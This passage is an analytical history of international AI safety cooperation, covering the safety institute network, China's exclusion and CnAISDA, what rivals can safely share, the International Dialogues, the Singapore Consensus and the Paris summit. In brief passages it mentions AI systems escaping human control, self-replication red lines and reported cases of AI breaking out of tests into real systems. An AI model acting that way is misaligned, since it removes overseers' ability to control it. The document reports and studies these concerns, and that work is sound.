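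But technical work of this kind has commercial consequences. CSIS argued that the network was a chance to extend American leadership in AI governance and to influence safety practices that would mostly affect American companies. The EU's AI Office had until May 2025 to develop codes of practice for the developers of the most powerful models, almost all of them American, and it might borrow from the network's work if that was ready in time. Working alongside the AI Office in the network was therefore valuable to Washington. A think tank's advice to the American government doesn't prove what the government wanted, but it shows that well-informed people in Washington saw the network as a place to pursue national interests. That isn't improper, but it makes it harder to treat membership as a purely scientific matter.

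The organisers also didn't choose the members by a purely technical rule. Elmgren and Guest point out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that neither Kenya nor Australia had a safety institute at the time. The EU's AI Office was a regulator that did almost no research. The organisers were flexible about what counted as an institute when they wanted a country to come.

### Why China was not a member

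China was not invited to San Francisco, although some individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, reports that observers speculated privately about the reasons. They suggested that China might have been too slow to set up an institute, that the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials might have held back for fear of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

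There was no single Chinese institute to invite, and Elmgren and Guest give several reasons. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body, and the two were competing for national status. The Beijing body shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted the British institute for a meeting in October 2024. Officials in the central government may also have been manoeuvring over staff, location and goals. The government wanted to lead in AI governance, so copying a British and American invention was awkward, and it would be more embarrassing if the network then turned China away.

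This account is somewhat circular, because China's lack of an institute was a reason not to invite it, and the fear of being rejected anyway was a reason not to create one. Kenya's case also weakens the account, since it shows that a country could join first and build an institute later. Several Chinese bodies were already doing the relevant work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, had produced a widely used platform for evaluating models and a benchmark that covers help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

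Security is a more serious explanation, since a rival could misuse methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. Adan and colleagues add that the United States had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI. But this better justifies excluding China from particular exchanges than from the whole network. Adan and colleagues thought even members should not share everything with one another. They suggested that methods for evaluating national security risks might be best kept among institutes whose governments already share intelligence, which would presumably exclude some founding members too.

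The remaining explanation is that the United States, as host, did not want the Chinese government there. Some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting it to Bletchley. According to Elmgren and Guest, Raimondo said two months before the launch that officials had not yet settled the list of scientists, which suggests they were willing to include Chinese scientists but had already decided against inviting the Chinese government. American officials had not refused all contact with their Chinese counterparts, and the two sides had met to discuss AI risk in May 2024.

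DigiChina considers the reason for China's absence unclear and thinks that the lack of an institute was at least part of it. That is probably an accurate account of what each side could say in public. But the group had formed at Bletchley, before most of its members had institutes, and it later made exceptions to its own rule for others. The most plausible reading is that the political choice to leave China out came first, and the missing institute made that choice easy to defend. China also refused to endorse the ministerial statement, although it could have done so, which suggests that Beijing wasn't pressing very hard to join.

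### CnAISDA: a Chinese counterpart

China presented its answer in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes its role as representing China in dialogue with AI safety institutions elsewhere. It is a coalition of eight existing organisations:

- three academic bodies: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
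- three AI research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- two bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: the think tank CAICT and CCID, a centre for industrial development.

The local institute that had called itself Beijing-AISI was not on the list.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the association, based on interviews with dozens of people and hundreds of Chinese documents. It traces the association to a small group of well-connected academics and former officials who had worried about catastrophic AI risks for years. The group includes Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who had called for tighter regulation just before the Bletchley summit, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at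 Tsinghua who advises China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in public, though its website does not mention her. The coalition meant that the government did not have to choose one of the competing institutions.

Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA did any work inside China. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Several of its members test models, but they do so separately. Some of their tests look for content that the government considers harmful to China's image, while others resemble Western tests, such as checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The quality of these tests is sometimes hard to judge from outside.

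The association's name includes the Chinese word *anquan*, which has long meant both safety and security and which the Communist Party often pairs with development. The English name puts "safety" before "development", and the Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders were adjusting the emphasis for each audience. CCID may have been included for a similar reason. It has little connection with AI and does some work for the military industry, so it could be providing administrative support or representing industry's interests among the safety experts.

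The founders' launch document was nonetheless direct about severe risks. They called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The ministers had planned similar work on thresholds in Seoul, without China's endorsement. The founders wanted the UN to be the main forum for consultation, with safety institutes sharing good practice alongside it. They also wanted the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models. That aim is in some tension with an article Fu published at the same time, in which she defended open-source AI, China's strength, as safer than the closed systems of leading Western companies. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

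CnAISDA removed the first obstacle to membership, at least in form, by giving foreign institutes a Chinese organisation to contact. They could hardly object to its being a coalition of existing organisations, because Canada, France and India had also built their institutes out of existing ones. It was less clear whether CnAISDA could commit the Chinese government to anything. Fu said that the association was "established with government support", but did not say which part of the government.

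The other obstacles remained. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that competed with the best American ones, and DigiChina expected this to harden opposition to Chinese participation. The new American administration cared more about the opportunities of AI than about its dangers. Members of Congress had proposed restrictions on AI research with China. The US government had also put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's eight members, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. This made BAAI legally risky for Americans to deal with. Singer and colleagues saw better chances outside the United States. The British institute had already approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming.

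### Ways to bring China in

Adan and colleagues made the most detailed proposal, for three grades of membership, just before the San Francisco meeting. Core members, with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associate members would join working groups and see some of the material, but would not vote. Observers would contribute to particular projects and have no formal part in decisions. Other international bodies, including the World Trade Organization, use similar grades to involve many participants and still get things done.

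China could be an associate member under this plan. The members could then work with it where interests overlap and exclude it elsewhere, much as Britain had done at Bletchley. But the associate grade was meant mainly for countries just starting work on AI safety, and China has some of the world's leading developers. Adan and colleagues admit that formal grades may offend countries that expected a higher one. They also propose a small secretariat, probably with permanent places for Britain and the United States. The Chinese government had worried about the embarrassment of a refusal, and it might see little value in a non-voting seat in a body run by those two countries.

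Another option is to admit Chinese institutions or individual scientists as observers without admitting the government. Adan and colleagues named possible candidates, including Yao, Xue, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. This is the least controversial route, and the organisers in San Francisco tried a version of it. It suits scientific questions well. For example, people at CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory can tell British testers how Chinese laboratories measure whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon.

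Admitting Chinese scientific organisations as observers works less well when participants have to make commitments. Elmgren and Guest warn that foreign institutes would have to guess which Chinese organisations have real influence, and could spend their time on the wrong ones. These organisations are also not clearly separate from the state. CAICT belongs to a ministry, and Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. A member that objects to dealing with the Chinese government may therefore object to them even as observers.

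Adan and colleagues also proposed working groups that exist only for a single project, such as compiling good practice on one risk. If cooperation with a Chinese laboratory went badly, the difficulty would end with the project, and the members would know more when they next had to decide. This seems the most practical of the proposals because nobody has to settle China's status in advance. However, the projects safe enough to share may not be the most important ones.

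Full membership for China is the hardest option to defend if core members really see all shared material, but it is less alarming given what Adan and colleagues thought the network should share. Their list of low-risk information includes how a country set up its institute, what to test models for, the software for running tests, and a definition of an AI incident. They advised companies against giving the whole network access to unreleased models, because the information was too sensitive even for some core members. If the members followed this advice, the dangerous knowledge would stay in bilateral arrangements, and the network would have much less to protect from China.

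Singer and colleagues put less emphasis on formal membership, suggesting that ideas about AI safety can spread between countries without it. They give the Chinese companies' domestic commitments as an example. Under their approach, governments would create conditions in which each country adopts sound practices for its own reasons. This is politically realistic because rivals would not have to join the same forum. But similar wording in two documents does not ensure that tests in Shanghai and London measure the same thing, and the network's main purpose is to produce comparable results.

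### The joint tests and the new name

The members have run several joint tests, which give some idea of what China missed. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried out the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. They examined its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to invent things when it should answer only from a supplied text. The main lesson was that small differences in how the institutes ran a test could change the result.

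Singapore led a larger exercise on languages, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Both human reviewers and another language model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated judge varied with the language and the type of harm. An institute that tests only in English, or trusts a model to judge the answers, can misjudge how safe a system is.

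A third exercise dealt with AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and were more interested in learning how to test agents than in comparing models.

Security seems a weak reason to exclude Chinese scientists from most of this work. The first two exercises used models that anyone could download, and the agent tasks came from public sources. The language work would have been an obvious place to use Chinese expertise, since the participants were testing in Mandarin. The cybersecurity work is the most likely exception. These exercises also provide little evidence about the most sensitive testing, which the American and British institutes do under their own agreements with companies.

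Around December 2025, the members replaced "safety" and "institutes" in the network's name with "Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The American and British institutes had already changed their names. The new name fits the joint tests better than the old one, and it weakens the argument that a country needs a safety institute to belong.

Even after the network changed its name, the United States and China talked outside it. In November 2026, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models, referring to talks between the two governments. The United States was by then prepared to discuss directly with China a subject its allies had been working on without China since Bletchley.

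## Technical cooperation between rivals: what can be shared and what has been tried

Technical cooperation means joint or parallel scientific work on making AI safe or checking that it is. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would be an example. Many researchers want international forums to concentrate on such work. They argue that scientists can agree on facts and methods while their governments are still arguing about rules, and that the work can continue when governments change. Chinese and Western scientists have tried this since 2023, through their own meetings and two series of joint reports.

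### The argument for keeping forums technical

Rivals find it hard to agree on rules because each side wonders who will lose more by obeying them. A limit on the size of new models, for example, would most hurt the country about to build the largest one. It should be easier to agree on a method for testing whether a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, because officials in Washington and Beijing would both like to know, and neither country has to give up a model to find out.

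Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Venice in September 2024 asked states to set AI safety apart as a cooperative area of academic and technical work (IDAIS, *Western and Chinese scientists*, 2024). Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, argue that countries can often agree on where research is needed, and share much of what they learn, "at little to no competitive cost". They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

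Some evidence suggests that research ties can survive political quarrels. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common home of Americans' foreign co-authors. It has stayed in first place since, although relations between the American and Chinese governments became much worse. However, a large majority of American papers on AI safety have no foreign co-author. The counts also leave out 2023 and 2024, because the data for those years were incomplete, so they provide little evidence about the period since AI safety became a subject for summits.

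### Capabilities, secrets and priorities

One objection to sharing safety research with a rival is that the research can make AI more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they rated highly. Researchers count it as a safety technique, but it also makes models perform better. A country that shared a technique like this would be giving its rival something of commercial and perhaps military value.

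Tests can also reveal secrets. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to a country's networks, researchers may need to know a lot about how those networks are built and where they are weak. Few governments would want a rival's scientists to learn that.

A third objection is that choosing what to measure is political. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios complained of "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" in international discussions of AI. Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'* reports his view that attention to safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Someone who thinks he is wrong about this could still accept part of his point, because a forum that studies biological weapons but not job losses has set a priority before running any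 tests.

Scientists can also bring politics into a text themselves. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which the Chinese-hosted World Internet Conference published. The text criticises export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" and adopts the Chinese diplomatic slogan about a community with a shared future for humankind. These passages are closer to a Chinese policy paper than to a scientific review.

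Political change can disrupt technical cooperation even between allies. The American and British institutes had tested models together since 2024, but at some point the Trump administration stopped American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models. It lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). That same autumn, the United States declined a French proposal for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. The French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told her country's Senate that Washington wanted to wait for its own assessment. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026) also quotes an anonymous White House official who called the French plan vague and feared needless bureaucracy. Scientists can keep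 publishing through disputes like these, but they can't keep testing unreleased models if a government tells the companies to stop providing them.

### Cold War precedents

Bucknall and colleagues begin by noting that rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both governments saw the benefit of avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

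This precedent is encouraging for AI safety methods that, like a lock, a developer can add to a model and describe separately. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably stopped AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, provided that sharing it revealed no commercial or military information. But many of the best-known methods are part of how developers train a model, so it would be hard to explain them without revealing something about how to build a good one.

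In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped them make progress on arms control agreements. The scientists had a clear purpose because their governments were already negotiating limits on testing and needed a way to check them. The United States and China have no comparable agreement on advanced AI for scientists to help verify.

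A later example, the Open Skies Treaty, shows how states can limit what an inspection reveals. Its members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so the host country knows in advance what the visitors will be able to see. The host may inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

### How Bucknall and colleagues grade the research

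Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cooperation. In *coordination*, the parties recognise that they share a view, or agree on a goal, and then pursue it separately. The ministers' statement in Seoul is the paper's example. In *collaboration*, the parties work together, as the American and British institutes did when they tested an OpenAI model. Rivals can coordinate without giving each other access to their laboratories, so a government that rules out collaboration with China may still have quite a lot to discuss with it.

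They then describe four ways in which cooperation with a rival can go wrong:

- It may advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones.
- It may advance the rival's capabilities in particular, which matters most to the country in the lead.
- It may expose sensitive information about other strategic technology or national infrastructure.
- It may give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in a system that both sides use.

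They apply these risks to four areas of research. *Verification* means checking whether a claim about an AI system or its hardware is true. *Protocols* are written procedures and good practice. *Infrastructure* includes shared software and computing power. *Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Their judgements are roughly as follows.

| Area | Capabilities everywhere | The rival's capabilities | Sensitive information | Opening for harm |
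|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Possible if a check uncovers something new | Possible, about chips or data centres | Hidden backdoors |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Minimal | Little, on most topics | No direct one, but states can bend standards |
| Infrastructure | Possible, because tools have many uses | Limited, because both sides have it | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse and tampering |
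| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Sensitive if testers share ways to draw out full ability | Depends on the subject | Depends on access to models |

Verification suits cooperation between rivals because the inspector checks something that the other side has already stated. If a developer says that it trained a model on a particular dataset, an inspector with the model and the dataset can try to confirm or refute the claim, which is a narrower task than working out from scratch what data the developer used. A method for confirming how much computing power went into a training run also doesn't help anyone train a better model. Rivals have a further reason to develop such methods together, because neither would trust a device that the other had designed alone.

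The main danger is that one side builds a flaw into the verification methods that lets it pretend to comply. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds such a flaw. Inspectors could also use a chip count as a pretext to learn about a data centre's security. The technology is also far from ready. Researchers already have difficulty proving mathematically that large conventional programs meet a specification, and they can't yet do this adequately for language models.

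Protocols suit cooperation between rivals because the parties write down what they already know. They could agree, for instance, on what counts as an AI incident and what a developer should report about one. They could set standards for protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, while keeping their own security arrangements private. Bucknall and colleagues also put scientific reviews such as the International AI Safety Report in this category.

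However, protocols are also the area where governments and companies have most to gain by pushing their own version. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of World Trade Organization rules, which require countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones in order to prevent favouritism. Chinese organisations have promoted standards that suit them through the International Telecommunication Union, and China can then use the trade rule to justify imposing these on foreign companies. Bucknall and colleagues regard this as an exception and say that the most influential standards bodies still work well. They nevertheless expect protocols to be the most politicised area of cooperation, although they consider it among the safest technically.

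Rivals can still reasonably cooperate on some infrastructure and evaluations, despite the lower grades for both. Software for running tests reveals little, even when particular tests are secret. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers is much less sensitive than testing its skill in cyberattacks, and cooperation helps with tests in many languages because they need people who know those languages. The institute network's joint tests were mostly of the less sensitive kind.

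The ranking covers only the dangers of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues say they did not try to compare the benefits, so the safest area to share could still achieve little. Verification methods, for example, are of limited use until a state has promised something that others want to verify. One can still argue for starting early, because the methods will take years to develop and governments may refuse to promise anything that nobody can check.

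All 22 authors work at institutions in Europe or North America, so their paper describes what one side thinks it could safely share. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Bengio helped to found the dialogues, so they had reasons to hope that cooperation would be possible. Chinese researchers might draw up a different list, perhaps paying more attention to whether American partners would use inspections to learn about Chinese chips.

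### An example: testing for biological danger

Within a single area of research, some information can be safe to share and some dangerous. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute each want to know whether new models would help someone make a biological weapon. They could share a test procedure, which would specify who takes part, how long they have, what the comparison group may use instead of the model, how experts mark the results and which result should cause alarm. Or they could share the test questions and their answers.

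Neither the procedure nor the questions would do much to improve AI in general. The procedure explains how to measure a model and gives a developer almost nothing to train it on. Developers might train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, but this would mostly make the test unreliable, because their models would score well from having seen the answers.

It is easier to see how sharing could help the rival in particular. Someone trying to make a model better at weapons work could use the questions to measure progress, a concern Bucknall and colleagues raise about tests of dangerous abilities. The procedure might help too, if it included the tricks testers use to get the best performance out of a model. For example, testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and some developers now build that instruction into their products. The institutes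 could leave such tricks out of the shared procedure, but then one might get better performance from the same model than the other, which would make their results harder to compare.

Sharing the test questions would reveal much more than sharing the procedure. The procedure shows little beyond the fact that a government runs such tests. Good questions concentrate on the steps where weapon makers tend to fail, so the full list would show what the government's experts consider the real obstacles. It might also show what they had learned from classified work.

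If two institutes shared test questions, each would have to rely on the other to protect them from thieves, including terrorists. A dishonest partner could do less harm with a shared testing procedure. It could argue for a weak version, perhaps with a time limit so short that every model looked harmless, but the other institute's scientists would have a fair chance of noticing.

It therefore makes sense to share the procedure and keep the questions private. Each institute would write its own questions and use them in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure test environments that keep the data private, which might eventually allow one institute to test the other's models without revealing its questions. Until then, different questions can produce different scores for the same model, and neither institute can be sure that the other ran the test honestly or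 reported the true result. The second problem is one of verification, which is another reason to work on verification first.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues are the longest-running attempt by scientists to agree across the political divide. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University convened the first in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. The non-profit FAR.AI organised it with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, so no government chose the participants. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) describes one purpose as informing talks between governments. The scientists warned that AI systems might escape human control. According to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they also said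 governments had a responsibility to "rein in reckless competition" and asked for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI.

The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024, and its participants drew "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions that unduly increase its own power. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* names Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Yao among the signatories. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also lists Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing research institute BAAI. An unofficial forum could include Huang, whereas US officials would have found a joint text with him awkward because their government has put BAAI on its export blacklist.

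In Venice that September the scientists asked for much more. They wanted emergency agreements and institutions through which states could coordinate, a framework requiring developers to show that their systems were safe, and more money for research on safety and verification. According to Noema, developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines from Beijing, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. On the second day the scientists presented the text to a group of policymakers. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, also attended.

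Scientists are entitled to make these proposals about law and trade, but the proposals go well beyond facts and methods. The dialogues show that Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a political programme when they don't have to negotiate for their governments. That is perhaps more surprising than an agreement on test methods would have been, but it is less useful as evidence that forums can stay technical.

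The fourth meeting was in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, Hinton, Yao and others discussed the danger that AI systems will pursue aims their makers never intended, and again asked for international cooperation. At the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, participants returned to the subject of loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems.

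It is hard to show that any government acted on these statements. Xi Jinping spoke in 2026 of the need to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI, and Yao and other participants have access to senior Chinese officials. But Xi could have taken the phrase from many places, and the Bletchley Declaration already used similar language.

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that many of the signatories, including Zhang and Huang, had signed an earlier statement that called for specific bans. The new statement didn't specify where the lines should be, which probably made it easier to sign. Transformer expected little action because the American government was opposed.

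A year later, twenty countries made a request that looks much like the Venice proposals. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) names Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey among the twenty. The governments pointed to recent cases of AI systems breaking out of tests and into real computer systems, and these seem a likelier cause of the request than a two-year-old statement from Venice. The scientists may still have helped by having a proposal ready. On the same day as the request, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

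### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore tried a more strictly technical approach. In April 2025 it brought together AI experts to agree on which safety problems most needed research, leaving policy aside. More than 100 people from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. They sorted the research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of a system after its release. Each area was meant to catch some of the failures that the others missed.

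The contributors to Singapore's second meeting, held in May 2026, show how wide a group a small state on good terms with both the United States and China can assemble. They included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also took part, as did staff of CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry. Nobody from the American government's institute is listed. The contributors gave their own views rather than their employers', which no doubt made it easier for some of them to attend.

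Singapore's government organised the meeting with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group, and the Future of Life Institute, an American group led by Max Tegmark. Chinese and Western organisations therefore took part in the drafting as well as the meeting. All four founders of the International Dialogues sat on the steering committee.

The participants agreed on some awkward subjects. Casper and Mindermann list the misuse of openly released models as a shared international concern, even though China supports open release. They want researchers to check, before release, what a model could do if someone retrained it for harm, and to find ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that users can't easily restore it. They added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because efforts to prevent harm had proved insufficient. They also ask for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents.

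An agreement about research is easier to reach than one about conduct, partly because it doesn't require anyone to act. The list covers four areas and dozens of topics, so most researchers could find their own work on it. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, a forum that discusses only research will miss much of the problem.

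Singapore followed through on its own initiative. At the New Delhi summit, its minister Josephine Teo named updating the consensus as a priority for the coming year, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The new edition appeared in July. The effect on other governments is harder to trace, because a research ministry might fund work on the list without mentioning the list, or might have funded the same work anyway.

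### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a review of the evidence on AI risks, and Bengio has led it from the start. The review has closer ties to states than any other scientific forum. The British government commissioned it, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and Britain's institute provides much of the secretariat.

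Thirty governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of an advisory panel for the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Some governments chose officials. The American member, Saif Khan, worked at the Commerce Department, and Britain nominated a departmental chief scientific adviser. Others chose academics, including China, which nominated Zeng Yi. The writers considered the panel's comments on a draft, but they had the final say over the text, and no government had to approve it. Bengio thanked the British government for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

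Under this arrangement, governments make nominations but don't control the findings. They get an early view and a chance to correct errors, but the writers don't have to remove a finding because one state dislikes it. Britain still has some influence through the secretariat, which supports the work from day to day. The panel has a wider membership than the institute network. It includes China, India, Brazil and several African countries, but covers fewer than a sixth of the UN's members.

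The second edition, published in February 2026, is a good test of the claim that the choice of subject is political. The first edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and had chapters on the gap between countries in AI research and on the concentration of the market in a few companies. For the second, Bengio and his colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and dropped the chapters on the research gap and market concentration. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio writes that the change followed extensive consultation and would let the report complement the new UN panel's work.

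That division of labour is sensible and probably made the review more useful to people who test advanced models. But it also moved the report away from subjects that matter most to countries without large AI companies. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw argued in his foreword that, for the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. Even if both editions described every risk accurately, one could still have served some countries' priorities better than the other.

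The United States withheld its support from the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio confirmed this and said American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The published lists fit his account. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a November 2025 update between the two editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still counted thirty countries on the panel. The second edition had 29 nominating nations, the same ones as before without the United States. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation. The administration may have objected to something in the text, or it may have wanted fewer international commitments, having left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

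The report on the dangers of advanced AI had lost the backing of the United States, where companies were building most of the leading systems, but work on it continued. American academics helped write the second edition, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed it. This supports the idea that technical work can survive a change of government, at least when it depends on published research and another state pays for the staff. China kept its place on the panel, although Zhipu AI, the Chinese company that had reviewed the first edition, did not review the second.

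The same few people are involved in all these projects. Russell, Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues with Bengio and are senior advisers to the report he chairs. Similar conclusions about loss of control from the dialogues, the Singapore Consensus and the report should therefore not count as three independent findings. The report has by far the strongest checks of the three, with outside reviewers and an advisory panel that its founders did not choose.

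The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations and has not led to any known law or treaty. It is meant to give officials from different countries a common account of the evidence, and British and Indian ministers have both praised it in those terms. Before the New Delhi summit, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that he didn't expect the summit to produce treaties, but that informal coordination mattered too. He thought countries would eventually want an agreement out of self-interest, as they had with nuclear weapons, because each would want the others to follow some rules.

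## Paris 2025: the United States and Britain refuse the text

Bengio and his colleagues published the first full edition of their report shortly before governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The ministers in Seoul had planned to propose thresholds for severe risk by then. France, the host, chose a different subject and called the meeting the AI Action Summit. The summit's statement mentions neither the report nor the thresholds. The United States and Britain, which had led the earlier work on testing, declined to endorse the statement.

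### From safety to "action"

President Emmanuel Macron wanted to discuss what AI could do for people and economies. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* takes "action" to mean the adoption of AI and calls the change of name the clearest sign of the shift in focus. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was not a separate topic and presumably came under trust.

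France also invited many more people. Britain had capped Bletchley at about 100 participants from 30 countries, according to CSIS, while Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) promised that companies of all sizes, researchers, non-governmental organizations and artists would attend, which addressed some of the complaints about Bletchley. CSIS thinks the size made agreement much harder but helped France attract investors.

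India co-chaired the summit, the first developing country to help run one. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French officials who led the working group on governance, say in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months and included 29 states, 6 international organizations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society groups. They wanted to find points of consensus and map the whole field, from technical standards and safety frameworks to ethics guidelines. It is unclear how much of the summit's final statement came from India.

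### The wording of the statement

The Paris statement is short and general. Most of the arguments about it concern a handful of phrases.

| Phrase | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| "inclusive and sustainable" | Spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and limiting the harm to the environment |
| "open AI models" | Models that anyone can download and adapt |
| "avoiding market concentration" | Keeping a few companies from dominating the industry |
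| "coordination in international governance" | Aligning the work of the UN and other bodies on AI |
| "information integrity" | A diplomatic term for protecting the public from false or manipulated content |

The signatories announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. These might produce useful data, but none involves testing advanced models.

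Only one paragraph deals with "Trust and Safety". In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note" the voluntary commitments companies made there, and promise to keep working on transparency and risks to information integrity. They do not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, the dangers that had most concerned them at Bletchley.

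### Who endorsed it

The Canadian list has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, although most press reports counted 61 signatories. It includes China, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada. All ten founding members of the institute network except the United States and Britain endorsed the statement. It therefore divided the states that had called themselves like-minded at Bletchley. Saudi Arabia, which had endorsed the main texts at Bletchley and Seoul, is also missing from the list.

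China's endorsement of the Paris statement surprised some observers. The statement calls for AI to be "human rights based" and mentions human rights law and gender equality, which makes it less likely that China had refused the Seoul ministers' text because of its references to human rights. A more likely reason is that the Seoul text included plans for risk thresholds and outside testing, which the Paris drafters left out. Endorsing the Paris statement also let China present itself as more cooperative than Washington, as the state broadcaster CGTN did in *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025).

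### Two refusals with different reasons

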